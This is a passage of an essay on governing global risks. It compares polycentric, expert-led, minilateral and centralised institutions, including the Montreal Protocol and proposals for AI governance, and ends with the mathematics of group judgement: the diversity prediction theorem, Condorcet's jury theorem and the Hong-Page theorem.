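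None of the 28 studies reviewed by Kellner and colleagues covered governance at the global scale, and most of the national and local ones were about Europe. Ten were single case studies and eleven compared several cases or sites, mainly through interviews, documents and observation. Kellner and colleagues asked about the role of the state, the spread of local action, local democratic preferences and power. They mention performance as another possible topic but did not choose it, so their review does not show whether polycentric systems cut emissions more than centralised ones would have.

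The evidence is strongest for learning between centres. Local initiatives did better when they exchanged know-how, and networks such as C40, which links large cities, and the European Union's Covenant of Mayors helped them do so. British city officials said they valued this. But cities also compete for investment and "green" jobs, which gives them a reason to keep good ideas to themselves, and a scheme that suits one city's rules may be useless under another's. Supporters also tend to overlook that centres learning from the same source become more alike and may make the same mistake, as the banks did. For example, C40 works with foundations and other partners that favour technical, market-based solutions, and one of the reviewed studies found that this limited its members' freedom to devise their own plans.

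On experiments, Kellner and colleagues cite earlier work that found many new approaches in use, but also found centres competing with and trying to replace one another. For experiments to improve decisions, institutions have to measure the results, drop what fails and spread what works. Kellner and colleagues also cite a 2023 review by Baldwin and colleagues, which found little research on how polycentric systems respond to such feedback.

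Three studies documented that citizens, scientists and local authorities who worked together produced rules specific to their area. This shows that the rules were different and probably more acceptable to the people involved, but not that they reduced emissions more than a standard rule would have.

The evidence is mixed on whether other institutions can fill in when a national government fails to act. California set its own vehicle standards when the federal government did little, and both California and Québec committed to the goals of the Paris climate agreement independently of their national governments. But other studies found that local and private efforts depended heavily on national targets, money and enforcement. If local bodies need the national government to function, they are a poor substitute for it when it fails. Where the state was absent, companies could present their business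 as greener than it was. One study also found that collaboration across many levels could block policy.

### Unequal power among the centres

Critics object that a few centres may still dominate a system that has many. Kellner and colleagues describe three ways the powerful can do this: by designing the rules, by deciding how far to carry them out, and by framing the problem. One study in their review found that organisations working on climate change across borders had multiplied, but their headquarters remained mostly in North America and Europe. At Australia's Great Barrier Reef, people with power over implementation avoided enforcing the relevant laws, and industry, politicians and parts of the media presented those laws as an obstacle to growth.

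McGinnis lists six typical failings of polycentric systems, starting with structural inequity and including complexity and poor coordination, but argues that even a flawed system gives people several ways to improve it. Groups without the money and staff to use those ways benefit much less from them.

A better reply is that a single centre does not remove unequal power. When the Basel Committee defined capital, it counted as capital some doubtful assets that were important to Japanese, American, French and German banks. Countries outside the committee had no such chance to shape the rules to suit their own banks. With several centres, they might have had other rules to adopt, although a small country that depends on foreign banks may not be free to choose them.

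### Duplication and relying on others

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau argued that duplication among agencies, which administrators usually treat as waste, can make an organisation more reliable than any of its parts, as spare components do in a machine. If three bodies watch for dangerous outbreaks and each misses one in ten, all three will miss only one in a thousand, provided their errors are independent. The argument depends mostly on that independence, since bodies that use the same data or assumptions will often miss the same outbreak.

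Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, explained in a 2004 article on guarding nuclear sites how extra protection can backfire. An added guard may be the attacker, as when two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984. People may also take greater risks because they believe a backup will save them. And guards who know others are on duty may pay less attention, which Sagan calls "social shirking".

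Shirking can cancel the whole benefit of having several institutions. Suppose that each of the three outbreak-watching bodies makes less effort because the other two exist, and now misses half of all outbreaks. Together they will miss one in eight, which is worse than one diligent body. The three do better than that body only if each misses less than about 46 per cent of outbreaks. Kellner and colleagues raise a related worry about climate policy, that national governments may shift responsibility onto cities and companies.

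Sagan's argument is a warning about design, and does not show that one body is generally safer than three. Governments can give each body a duty it cannot pass on, publish what each one caught and missed, and make sure the bodies draw on different sources. These measures cost money and work against the close cooperation that helps centres learn from each other.

### When the first failure is final

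Trial and error is central to the theory. Paul Dragos Aligica, another scholar in the Ostroms' tradition, considers the ability to correct errors perhaps the most desirable trait of polycentric systems, according to McGinnis. But a society can correct only the errors it survives. If ten governments each try a different way of controlling an engineered pathogen and one government lets it escape, the other nine may have no chance to use the lesson. Each extra centre with the power to act is also another that might misjudge the danger, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

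One reply is that regulators can experiment with different precautions without waiting for a catastrophe. They can count laboratory accidents under different licensing rules, or test how quickly different warning systems detect a harmless substitute. These comparisons help only to the extent that small failures predict large ones, which is uncertain for dangers nobody has seen. Another reply is that a uniform rule is also an experiment, carried out on everyone at once. If the rule is mistaken, no country is doing something different that might reveal the mistake in time.

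For hazards that spread everywhere, the safest way to use variety may be for all countries to accept a common minimum standard and then try different ways of exceeding it, as Switzerland and Britain have done with bank capital. The minimum has to be chosen carefully, since Basel's requirements were also a minimum and their risk weights steered banks towards the same assets. Romano thinks a plain limit on borrowing is safer as a common rule because it does not favour any particular asset. A comparable rule for laboratories might cap the number of serious accidents and leave the choice of methods open. Some institution would still need the authority to set the cap and enforce it on governments that would prefer to ignore it.

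## The case for small, expert or like-minded bodies

A body that set a worldwide cap on laboratory accidents would need to understand laboratories, win over the countries that run most of them, and stop those countries from taking the question to a more lenient body. Defenders of small or central bodies usually focus on one of these needs, so they recommend different institutions. Some favor a panel of experts such as virologists, which may have no influence over governments. Others favor a group of the governments with the most laboratories, which may know little virology. Others favor a single authority, which need not be small, since the World Trade Organization (WTO) has more than 160 members.

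### Competence as a condition of power

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that it would be wrong to force a patient to submit to an incompetent surgeon, or to enforce a guilty verdict from jurors who had paid no attention to the trial. He generalises from such cases to a "competence principle" for decisions that take away people's lives, liberty or property by force, or greatly alter their prospects. The principle holds that such a decision is unjust if the people who make it are incompetent or morally unreasonable, or if they make it in an incompetent or unreasonable way. Brennan applies this to police officers, judges, central bankers and politicians, and then to voters, who he thinks should have to show some competence before they may vote. Philosophers call a system "epistocratic" to the extent that it makes knowledge a legal requirement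 for power.

The principle concerns how people decide, whether or not they turn out to be right. A doctor who takes advice from a witch doctor wrongs the patient even if the drug happens to work. The principle therefore suits rare catastrophes, where results are poor evidence of how well people decided. It also suits the high stakes, since if one defendant is entitled to a competent jury, the billions of people whom an escaped virus could reach seem entitled to competent regulators.

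Widening a group can also add noise. Suppose three engineers estimate how long a vaccine factory will take to switch to a new product. Each is typically wrong by 10 days, in either direction and independently of the others, so their average is typically wrong by about 6. If nine people who are typically wrong by 40 days join them, and all twelve estimates count equally, the typical error rises to about 10 days, no better than one engineer alone.

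But the comparison reverses if the engineers share a mistake. Suppose they all learned from a manual that understates the time by 15 days, and the nine newcomers did not. The engineers' average is now typically wrong by about 16 days, and the average of all twelve by only about 11. Specialists often share teachers, textbooks and data. The newcomers may also share a misconception, and adding them could then make the average worse. It would usually be better to add engineers who trained elsewhere, because they also know about factories but are less likely to have used the same manual.

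Experts can also be at least as eager as ordinary citizens to seize on ideologically convenient ideas, argue critics of Brennan and the economist Bryan Caplan in Crooked Timber's *No-Bullshit Democracy* (2023). The critics say this applies to themselves as well as to Brennan and Caplan.

Brennan's argument supports small bodies less than it first appears to. The philosopher David Estlund objects to arguments for epistocracy, arguing that knowing more than other people does not entitle anyone to rule them. Brennan replied in a comment on Econlib (2011) that his principle is a reason to keep power from the incompetent, but does not by itself establish that anyone else should have it. The principle therefore sets a minimum standard of competence for members. Thirty people who all meet that standard would satisfy the principle as well as the three most competent people in the world, however varied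 the thirty are.

Someone has to write the test, however, and Brennan accepts that epistocracy seems to break another requirement of justice, that the distribution of power be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. He defends it as less unjust than universal suffrage and thinks it would probably produce better results, though he says we do not know for sure. Agreeing on a test would be harder between countries, because governments would distrust one that other governments had written.

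Choosing experts by their track record also works only where they have one. Surgeons perform hundreds of operations, and astronomers can soon check whether an asteroid is where they predicted, but nobody has a track record of preventing human extinction. The case for experts is therefore strong on technical questions, such as an asteroid's path or how a virus spreads, but weaker on whether to act, which depends partly on what people are willing to give up. The experts on WHO's 2022 mpox committee, for example, could not agree on whether to act.

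### The few states that matter most

Governments also have to agree on who will do what, and this gets harder as their number grows. Twenty states form 190 pairs, any of which may need a side deal, while 200 states form 19,900. In *Minilateralism* (2009), Moisés Naím of the magazine *Foreign Policy* proposed that governments stop seeking agreement among all countries and bring together the smallest number that can have the largest effect on a problem. He put this "magic number" at about 20 for climate change, because the 20 largest polluters produced 75 per cent of greenhouse gases, and at 21 for nuclear proliferation. Under his proposal, any other country could join later if it accepted the rules.

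In *A minilateral solution for global climate change?*, Falkner (2015) explains that small groups might agree on more because they have fewer interests to reconcile, and because negotiators behind closed doors have less reason to posture and more chance to build trust. The political scientist David Victor, whom Falkner quotes, favours building agreements around the core interests of a few countries. At the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, two weeks of talks among all the parties failed to produce a treaty. A handful of leaders, including those of the United States, China and India, then met informally and agreed on a short accord.

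The Copenhagen example also shows the limits of the method. Falkner points out that the leaders succeeded because they avoided the hardest question, how to divide the burden of cutting emissions. Their countries disagreed about that for reasons unrelated to the size of the meeting. A group limited to countries that already wanted deep cuts could have gone further, but it would have left out some of the largest emitters. Clubs often have to choose between including the states that matter most and including only those that already agree.

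It is also unclear which states matter most. Falkner reviewed proposals for groups of two to about twenty members. Only China, the United States, the European Union, Russia and India ranked in the top ten for all three of emissions, economic output and population. Naím's own climate group consists of the countries that cause the problem, but his HIV/AIDS group consists of the 19 countries where most of the victims die.

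The method suits some hazards better than others. Greenhouse gases add up, so states that produce 75 per cent of them could remove most of the problem even if everyone else did nothing. But a club with 95 per cent of the world's high-risk laboratories would still be exposed to accidents in the other 5 per cent. Deflecting an asteroid is the easiest case, because one state with a suitable spacecraft could do it for everyone.

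Naím expects excluded countries to call the approach undemocratic, but replies that small deals can be the foundation for larger ones. Expanding a deal this way depends on outsiders wanting to join. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began with 23 members and grew into the WTO, which had 161 by 2015. Falkner attributes this growth largely to lower tariffs and access to markets, which outsiders could get only by joining. But a stable climate benefits every country, whether or not it joins a climate agreement. The economist William Nordhaus therefore proposed that a climate club charge a tariff on imports from non-members, and estimated that 2 per cent might be enough. Falkner expects the targeted countries to fight such a tariff rather than give in, as the United States, China and India did when the European Union tried to include foreign airlines in its carbon market.

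Small clubs also face a legal difficulty, because a treaty generally binds only the states that accept it, so a country outside the club does not breach the treaty by ignoring its rules. Opinio Juris' *Debating "Minilateralism"* (2009) criticized Naím and the bloggers who responded to him for almost ignoring law and norms.

Some groups of states cooperate without a treaty. *Ad hoc coalitions in global governance* by Reykers and colleagues (2023) defines such coalitions as autonomous arrangements that partners set up at short notice, for one task and a limited time. *The Institutional Dynamics of Global Governance in Hard Times* by Faude and Karlsrud (2025) groups them with other "low-cost institutions". These include the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose members cooperate to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, and Gavi, a public-private partnership that supplies vaccines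 to poorer countries. Low-cost institutions have multiplied partly because older organisations are deadlocked. In 2024 the UN Security Council held a record number of meetings but passed the fewest resolutions since 1991.

Faude and Karlsrud report that even people who welcome informal arrangements admit that, without the power to adopt binding rules, these do badly where states disagree about who should pay, have reason to cheat and can hide it. An informal coalition could share outbreak data, for example, but would be a poor way to enforce a ban on biological weapons, because a secret programme is hard to detect. Reykers and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how ad hoc coalitions affect the established organisations they work beside.

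### How the ozone treaty grew

The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a rare environmental agreement that began with few members and grew to include every country. Two dozen countries and the European Economic Community signed it in 1987. Ratifications by the Community and eight European countries ensured it would take effect in January 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europeans OK Pact to Limit Ozone-Destroying Chemicals* (1988). Its first requirements were modest. Members had to hold their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, at the 1986 level and halve it by the late 1990s.

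The treaty's requirements became stricter as more countries joined. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, credits much of this to an unusual rule. A two-thirds majority can tighten the timetable for chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds all members six months after they receive notice, even those that voted against it. This is how the original 50 per cent cut for developed countries became a complete phase-out by 1996. *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* also lets any country adopt stricter measures than it requires.

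Open membership was not enough to bring in new countries. The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but few of the important ones signed. It also allowed trade in the chemicals only between members, which put pressure on countries that needed to import them. China and India could make their own and stayed out. This was a serious gap, since by one estimate the two countries would account for a third of the world's CFC consumption by 2008.

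Members solved the problem in 1990 by giving developing countries money and more voting power. They created a Multilateral Fund to help those countries switch to other chemicals, and gave them half the seats on its executive committee. They also changed the voting rule for tightening the timetable. The required two-thirds majority originally had to include countries responsible for at least half of world consumption, which protected the largest users. Under the new rule, that majority had to include a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed ones. DeSombre reports that China joined immediately, and India and Brazil followed in 1992. By early 1999 rich countries had paid in more than $847 million.

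Widening the treaty this way had a drawback. China applied for money to convert one plant that made halons, a group of ozone-destroying chemicals used in fire extinguishers, while it was building others. The fund's committee stopped this. In 2000 DeSombre was still unsure whether developing countries would give up the chemicals, but they have since done so almost completely.

The history of the ozone agreement supports part of Naím's argument, because a small group started without waiting for everyone. But the countries that joined later had been free to sign from the beginning, and the founders could not have saved the ozone layer without them. The agreement succeeded after its members gave developing countries more power over it, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that a small group should keep control.

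Several features of the ozone problem may also be hard to find elsewhere. The treaty covered specific, man-made chemicals with a limited range of uses. American manufacturers expected strict laws at home, so they wanted their foreign competitors to face similar ones. Some also stood to profit from selling replacements. These still had to be developed, although people often assume they were ready in advance. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had stopped looking for most of them around 1980 and resumed in 1986, when regulation seemed likely. Many replacements cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, and companies developed them because the treaty guaranteed customers. By contrast, it is hard to think of a product that companies could sell in place of dangerous biological research.

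The trade limits would also be harder to copy. Falkner notes that no country challenged them under trade law, partly because all the major economies had accepted the ozone treaty. Large emitters of greenhouse gases share no such commitment.

### One authority instead of many

Even as the ozone treaty succeeded, it worked against efforts to protect the climate, because it encouraged companies to replace CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments did not fix this until 2016, when they amended the treaty to cut hydrofluorocarbons too. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the episode to illustrate what can happen when no institution has authority over treaties that overlap. The fix took almost thirty years, though an advocate of polycentric governance might answer that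 it came from one of the separate treaties.

Cihon and colleagues asked whether a single global institution should oversee artificial intelligence (AI), or at least a group of related AI issues such as military uses. They looked for lessons in the history of trade, environmental and other agreements. Their main example of what a central body can achieve is the WTO, whose rules became the basis of world trade. Negotiators of environmental treaties now avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with those rules. The Montreal Protocol does limit trade, but its limits date from before the WTO existed. The WTO's influence is impressive evidence of authority, but it also suggests that a body powerful enough to end contradictions between rules may do so by discouraging useful policies in other fields.

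Centralisation may also help poorer participants. If ten institutions discuss AI in ten cities, a large government can afford to send people to all of them, but small states and campaign groups cannot. A single body could therefore hear from a wider range of people than many separate ones, although decentralised arrangements are usually assumed to be more inclusive. Separate institutions also each have to hire their own technical experts, who are scarce.

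Separate bodies also allow "forum shopping", in which a government or company takes an issue to the body most likely to give it what it wants. Rich countries did this with intellectual property. They resisted dealing with it at the UN's trade and development conference, where poorer countries had more influence, and moved it first to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO. Cihon and colleagues note that the United States led most of the successful cases of forum shopping.

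But changing forums can help a good proposal succeed. Campaigners who could not get a ban on landmines through the existing weapons talks got one through a separate process, which led to the Ottawa Treaty. When the same talks made slow progress on autonomous weapons, activists threatened to repeat the tactic. Cihon and colleagues do not decide whether forum shopping does more good than harm. Much depends on whether the original forum is blocking a useful proposal or a harmful one, and a rule against leaving would apply in both cases.

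Cihon and colleagues worry most that a central body would be slow to create and hard to change. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took eleven years from the start of negotiations to come into force, and AI could change a great deal in that time. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target. As an example of regulatory capture, in which a body comes under the influence of the interests it should control, they cite undue corporate influence at the WHO during the 2009 influenza pandemic. Having many separate bodies offers only partial protection, because the richest companies and states can lobby all of them. But if one central body fails, everything it governs suffers at once, and if it survives without being effective, it may block better ones. Cihon and colleagues call a badly designed institution that nobody can replace "a fate worse than fragmentation".

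Good design could reduce some of these dangers. Governments could give the rules expiry dates, renegotiate them at fixed intervals, or start with a few issues and add others later. Cihon and colleagues think such details matter more than centralisation itself. They also concede that the WTO, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank all had American support, so the strength of these institutions may have come from the United States rather than from their structure. The leading AI powers may be among the states least willing to accept global regulation, and putting one institution in charge would not make them more willing.

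For these reasons, Cihon and colleagues did not recommend a central AI body in 2020. They proposed watching whether existing institutions contradicted one another, cooperated, and filled gaps in the rules, and then deciding whether centralisation was worth the risk. Their historical cases show what can go right or wrong, but not how often, because Cihon and colleagues did not take a systematic sample.

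They also expected fragmentation to continue for the time being. Faude and Karlsrud's account of global governance in 2025 suggests that the obstacles to a central body have since grown. Power is spread among more states with conflicting aims, nationalist governments resist giving up sovereignty, and most formal organisations need consensus or a very large majority to change their rules. Some of the scholars they discuss argue that inclusiveness is the reason the United States has been withdrawing from bodies such as the WTO and turning to smaller, more exclusive clubs. A new central authority might therefore have to start as a club of willing states. It would then need something to offer the countries outside, as the ozone treaty did with China and India.

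## When do errors cancel out? The mathematics of group judgement

The arguments for varied worldviews and for small expert panels both depend partly on how people's mistakes combine. The mathematics is clearest for groups with a simple task, such as averaging estimates, voting between two options, or taking turns to improve a plan.

### Averaging estimates

Suppose that n people estimate a quantity whose true value is T. Person i gives the estimate xᵢ, and c is the average of all the estimates. Each person's error has two parts, the gap between their estimate and the average, and the gap between the average and the truth:

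xᵢ − T = (xᵢ − c) + (c − T)

Squaring both sides gives:

(xᵢ − T)² = (xᵢ − c)² + 2(xᵢ − c)(c − T) + (c − T)²

Now take the average over all n people. The middle term vanishes, because the estimates above c and the estimates below it balance exactly. Rearranging the rest gives:

squared error of the average = average individual squared error − variance of the estimates

The variance is the average squared gap between the estimates and c, so it measures how much people disagree. The social scientist Scott Page (2007) calls this equation the diversity prediction theorem in *Making the Difference*. It holds for any set of numbers, so the squared error of the average estimate can never exceed the average squared error of the individual estimates.

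For example, suppose three officials estimate that a vaccine will take 10, 20 and 60 weeks, and it takes 25. Their squared errors are 225, 25 and 1,225, which average 491.7. Their average estimate is 30, and the variance around it is 466.7. Subtracting the variance from the average squared error gives 25, the square of the average estimate's five-week error. The estimate of 60 was the least accurate, but it improved the average because it was too high while the others were too low. Without it, the average would have been 15, which is ten weeks out.

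Now a fourth official guesses 150. The variance rises from 466.7 to 3,050, so the group is far more diverse. But the average individual squared error rises even more, to 4,275, so the squared error of the average rises from 25 to 1,225. The officials' joint estimate is now 60 weeks, 35 weeks off.

Page writes that diversity "matters just as much as individual ability" in prediction, because the two terms have equal weight in the equation. In *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) objects that nobody can raise one term while holding the other fixed, since both depend on the same estimates. Romaniega also quotes a lecture in which Page blamed the madness of crowds on like-minded people who are all wrong. The four officials are a counterexample, because they disagree enormously and their average is still bad. Page has made the same point elsewhere,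 writing that choosing the most diverse group would make even less sense than choosing the most accurate individuals.

Individual accuracy is also a poor guide to who should join. The first three officials average 30, so any fourth guess between −10 and 30 would bring the average closer to the true figure of 25 weeks. A guess of 0 is 25 weeks out but would move the average to 22.5, while a guess of 40 is only 15 weeks out but would move it further away, to 32.5. Choosing a member this way would require knowing whether the average was too high or too low, and anyone who knew that could adjust the estimate without the group.

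An average prediction can be very accurate when the individual errors happen to offset each other. Page averaged seven analysts' predictions of the top dozen picks in the 2005 draft, in which American football teams choose new players. The analysts' squared errors averaged 137.3, and the best analyst's was 75. The averaged prediction had a squared error of 34.4. Page adds that a crowd will not always beat its best member.

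### When judges share mistakes

A body must choose its members before it knows the truth, so it needs to know how their errors tend to be related. Suppose n judges have no consistent tendency to guess too high or too low, each judge's error has variance s², and any two judges' errors have correlation r. If r is 0, their errors are unrelated, and if r is 1, they always make the same mistake.

When we add up the judges' errors, each judge contributes s² to the variance of the total. There are also n(n − 1) ways to pick one judge and then another, and each contributes rs². The average is the total divided by n, so we divide the variance by n²:

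variance of the average's error = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Adding judges shrinks the second term but not the first. If twenty judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average has an error variance of 0.525s². For five judges with a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 0.28s². Each of the five could have a typical error 37 per cent larger than each of the twenty, and their average would still be as accurate. With a correlation of 0.5, no number of judges can bring the variance below 0.5s², which two judges with uncorrelated errors would achieve.

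The same arithmetic shows how much accuracy is worth giving up for an independent view. If five experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average is 0.6s². A sixth such expert lowers it only to 0.583s², while an equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs lowers it to 0.444s². The outsider would remain the better choice until their typical error was about 2.4 times an expert's. But if the five experts' errors were already unrelated, adding an outsider whose typical error was only one and a half times theirs would not improve the average. Outsiders are therefore much more valuable to a panel whose members have similar training and data than to one that is already varied.

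If all the judges also share a bias, such as underestimating delays by ten days, the squared error increases by the square of that bias. Adding more similar judges cannot remove this increase.

### Majority votes

The Marquis de Condorcet studied votes between two options, one of which is correct. If voters judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 65 per cent of the time in a group of three, 75 per cent in a group of 11 and 98 per cent in a group of 101.

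The theorem also implies that when each voter is wrong more often than right, the majority is even more likely to be wrong. If each of the 101 voters is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 2 per cent of the time. Romaniega emphasises that the theorem does not support adding voters without regard to their competence.

Correlation between members' judgements limits how much a group can gain by adding members. Suppose that on half of all questions every member follows the same briefing, which is right 60 per cent of the time, and on the other half they judge independently, each with the same 60 per cent accuracy. Any two votes then have a correlation of 0.5. A majority vote of 101 members is right 79 per cent of the time, about as often as a majority vote of 17 fully independent members, and no number of extra members could raise this above 80 per cent.

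WHO's 2022 mpox committee split nine to six against declaring an emergency. If there was a right answer, each member had an independent 60 per cent chance of finding it, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, then the majority had only a 77 per cent chance of being right. But the members had heard the same presentations and talked to one another, so their votes were probably weaker evidence than this calculation assumes.

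When dangers are rare, someone can be right most of the time by dismissing every warning. Suppose that one warning in a hundred is real, and that each of 101 independent members correctly dismisses 90 per cent of false alarms but recognises only 40 per cent of real warnings. Each member is right about nine times in ten overall, but a majority vote would miss 98 per cent of the real warnings, while one member deciding alone would miss 60 per cent. Real warnings still receive four times as many votes as false ones on average, so the group could catch more of them by raising the alarm at a lower threshold. Condorcet's condition therefore has to hold separately for real warnings and for false alarms.

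### Taking turns to improve a plan

Averaging and voting treat people's judgements as fixed, but committee members can build on one another's ideas. Lu Hong and Scott Page modelled this in a 2004 article, which is the source of the theorem Cremer and Kemp cite.

The Hong-Page theorem assumes a finite list of possible solutions to a problem, which everyone ranks in the same order, without ties. Each "solver" has a fixed rule for replacing one solution with another. The rule never makes a solution worse, and applying it a second time gets no further. No solver can find the best solution from every starting point, but for every solution except the best, at least one solver can improve on it. One solver has a higher average score than all the others. Solvers in a group take turns until none of them can improve the solution.

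The theorem assumes a pool with unlimited copies of every solver. It states that, with probability one, there are numbers N and N₁ for which N₁ solvers drawn at random outperform the N₁ individually best solvers from a separate random draw of N.

Romaniega gives an example with four solutions and three solvers:

| Starting solution | Value | Solver 1 moves to | Solver 2 moves to | Solver 3 moves to |
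|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |

Solver 1 finishes at b when it starts at a or b, and at d from the other two starting points. If all four starting points are equally likely, it averages 0.75. Solvers 2 and 3 each average 0.69, so Solver 1 is the best individual. But a thousand copies of Solver 1 would still average 0.75, because they would all get stuck at b whenever they started at a or b.

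When all three work together from a, Solver 1 moves the group to b and gets stuck there. Solver 2 then moves it to c, and Solver 1 moves it to d, the best solution. The three reach d from every starting point, so their average is 1.

Solvers 1 and 2 together reach d from every starting point without Solver 3, whereas Solvers 1 and 3 together do no better than Solver 1 alone. Nobody could have picked the better partner from individual scores, because Solvers 2 and 3 have the same score. Romaniega also writes that no group without Solver 1 could outperform it in this example, but this is wrong by the average score that the theorem uses. Solvers 2 and 3 together finish at c when they start from a, b or c, and at d when they start from d, for an average of 0.81. This is higher than the average for Solver 1, the best individual solver, because Solvers 2 and 3 get stuck in different places.

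### The dispute over the theorem

Page summarised the theorem as "diversity trumps ability" and called it a logical truth like Pythagoras's theorem. In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that Page's theorem is little more than a restatement of its assumptions.

Thompson explains the proof with a die whose six faces each represent a different solver, with Solver 1 the best. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce at least one copy of each solver, and by assumption all six together always find the best solution. The fifty best solvers from 10,000 throws will almost certainly all be copies of Solver 1, which by assumption perform no better than one copy. The theorem therefore compares the whole pool with its single best member, so the pool unsurprisingly does better.

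This is very different from the choice employers face. Hong and Page ask whether an organisation with 1,000 applicants should hire the twenty with the highest scores or twenty at random, and say that the theorem gives conditions under which the random twenty are better. But in practice the twenty highest scorers would be different people. If Solvers 1 and 2 in the example above were the two best individuals, hiring by ability would have found the perfect team.

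Romaniega adds that real people with the same abilities could divide the work, or get further with more time. If copies can do either, the theorem's conclusion no longer follows. Hong and Page say that exact copies are a by-product of the simplified, finite version of their model, and that in the general version the best solvers are only similar to each other. Romaniega answers that the general version has to assume this similarity too. The assumption may well be true of experts who trained together, but studies of experts would have to show it.

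Thompson also found an error in the theorem's original statement. It required only that, for every solution short of the best, some solver would move to a different one. If two solutions are equally good, solvers can move back and forth between them forever. The economist Daniel Kuehn replied that a simple tie-breaking rule fixes this, but Romaniega points out that breaking a tie between two mediocre solutions doesn't help anyone find the best one. Page replied that the condition was meant to require a solver who can find a better solution, and his 2007 article does explain it that way. The theorem is valid with that requirement, so its assumptions matter more than the error.

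The assumption that nobody makes a solution worse is much harder to defend, because in a real committee a persuasive but mistaken member can talk the others out of a good plan. Landemore, on whose work Stevenson draws, has argued that including one more uninformed person can at most delay a discussion, which is true in the model. Romaniega proves a rival theorem to show how much the result depends on this assumption. In it, a discussion ends in deadlock if one member reverses another's change. A group of fairly similar people who never make anything worse always finds the best solution, while a highly varied group with one member who makes one solution worse sometimes gets stuck. Romaniega does not claim that the rival theorem describes society, and it is as one-sided as the original, since only the varied group contains anyone who makes mistakes.

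The solvers must also agree on what counts as an improvement. Romaniega notes that this assumption suits technical problems but not democratic politics, where people have different values. *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?* (2025) similarly criticises models of scientific research for assuming that scientists with the same evidence will agree on the value of each approach. If the solvers disagree about what counts as an improvement, taking turns doesn't move them toward a shared goal. A member who wants fewer emissions whatever the consequences and a member who wants growth might keep undoing each other's changes to a climate plan.

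A more modest reading of the theorem survives these objections. In comments on the model, Conor Mayo-Wilson compares choosing a problem-solving team with choosing runners for a relay race, where a coach picks the fastest. Hong and Page showed that the best individuals do not necessarily make the best team. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) also accept the proof as valid, but they call the result a weak claim about what is possible and say that nobody can responsibly infer from it how a real group of limited size will perform.

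### Random problems and regular ones

Many defenders rely more on a computer simulation in the same 2004 article. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) repeats the simulation and then changes its assumptions one at a time.

In the simulation, 2,000 possible solutions form a ring, each with a random value from 1 to 100. A solver is a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 12, so there are 1,320 possible solvers. A solver with the steps 3, 7 and 12 looks three places ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then tries seven places, then twelve, and keeps going until none of the three helps. Solvers work in groups of nine, taking turns in this way. Grim and colleagues found that, over 1,000 rings, groups of nine random solvers reached an average value of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for the nine best individuals. The random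 group won 97.6 per cent of the time, though by only about 2 per cent.

Thompson had argued that the random group won because it was random, since randomness often improves computer algorithms. In Thompson's own runs, groups with the maximum possible diversity did worse than typical random groups. But those runs used Hong and Page's measure of diversity, which compared step lengths position by position and so rated the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, although they contain the same steps. Grim and colleagues instead built groups that covered as many different step lengths as possible. These groups clearly outperformed random ones, so the defenders of diversity have the better evidence on this point. Daniel Singer, one of the co-authors, made a similar argument against Thompson in a separate article.

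The simulation is much weaker as evidence about experts. Because the values are random, a solver who does best on one ring is no more likely than any other to do well on the next. Grim and colleagues suggest that the "best" solvers are really the luckiest. An expert on fuel efficiency should be able to judge next year's cars as well as this year's, but the original simulation doesn't include that kind of skill.

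Grim and colleagues therefore made the problems more regular. They assigned random values to only some of the points and joined these with straight lines, so that neighbouring solutions had similar values. The random groups' advantage shrank as the average distance between these points increased, and it disappeared at a distance of about four. Beyond that, groups of the best individuals did slightly better (0.760 against 0.756 at a distance of six). At roughly the same point where the advantage disappeared, solvers who did well on one problem also began to do well on others like it, as experts would.

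Grim and colleagues then allowed longer steps, which made more methods possible. Random groups won again once the longest step was about three times the distance between the random points. They also did better when everyone searched at once from the same place and then moved to the best solution anyone had found. Random groups tended to beat groups of the best individuals when groups were large, but to lose to them when groups were small. Groups that mixed the two kinds of member often did better than either.

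Reijula and Kuorikoski found a further reason why random groups do well in the original simulation. With ten members, nearly half of the random groups had all twelve possible steps between them, and only 13 per cent lacked more than two, so they could succeed by trying almost everything. A real committee is unlikely to manage this, because nobody can list every way of thinking about a pandemic, and twenty people will not cover them all. When Reijula and Kuorikoski added a staircase of rising values that the right steps could climb, able groups did better when the staircase was simpler and when groups were small, while random groups did slightly better when it was complex and when groups were large. In another of Hong and Page's models, where each solution is a string of yes-or-no choices, Reijula and Kuorikoski found no systematic difference between able and random groups.

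These simulations cannot show how often diverse groups would outperform specialists in practice, but they suggest when each might do better. If small changes to a plan usually have small effects, as with the size of a vaccine stockpile, skilled specialists should have an advantage because experience of similar plans helps. If the plan has many parts that interact unpredictably, and many different methods might work, a wider mix of people is more promising.

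### Covering more ground

In *Ability and Diversity of Skills* (2023), Geller and Misiurewicz built a simpler model, without copies, in which both ability and diversity always help. There are twenty skills, and only some of them work on each problem. A team makes progress if at least one member succeeds with a skill that works.

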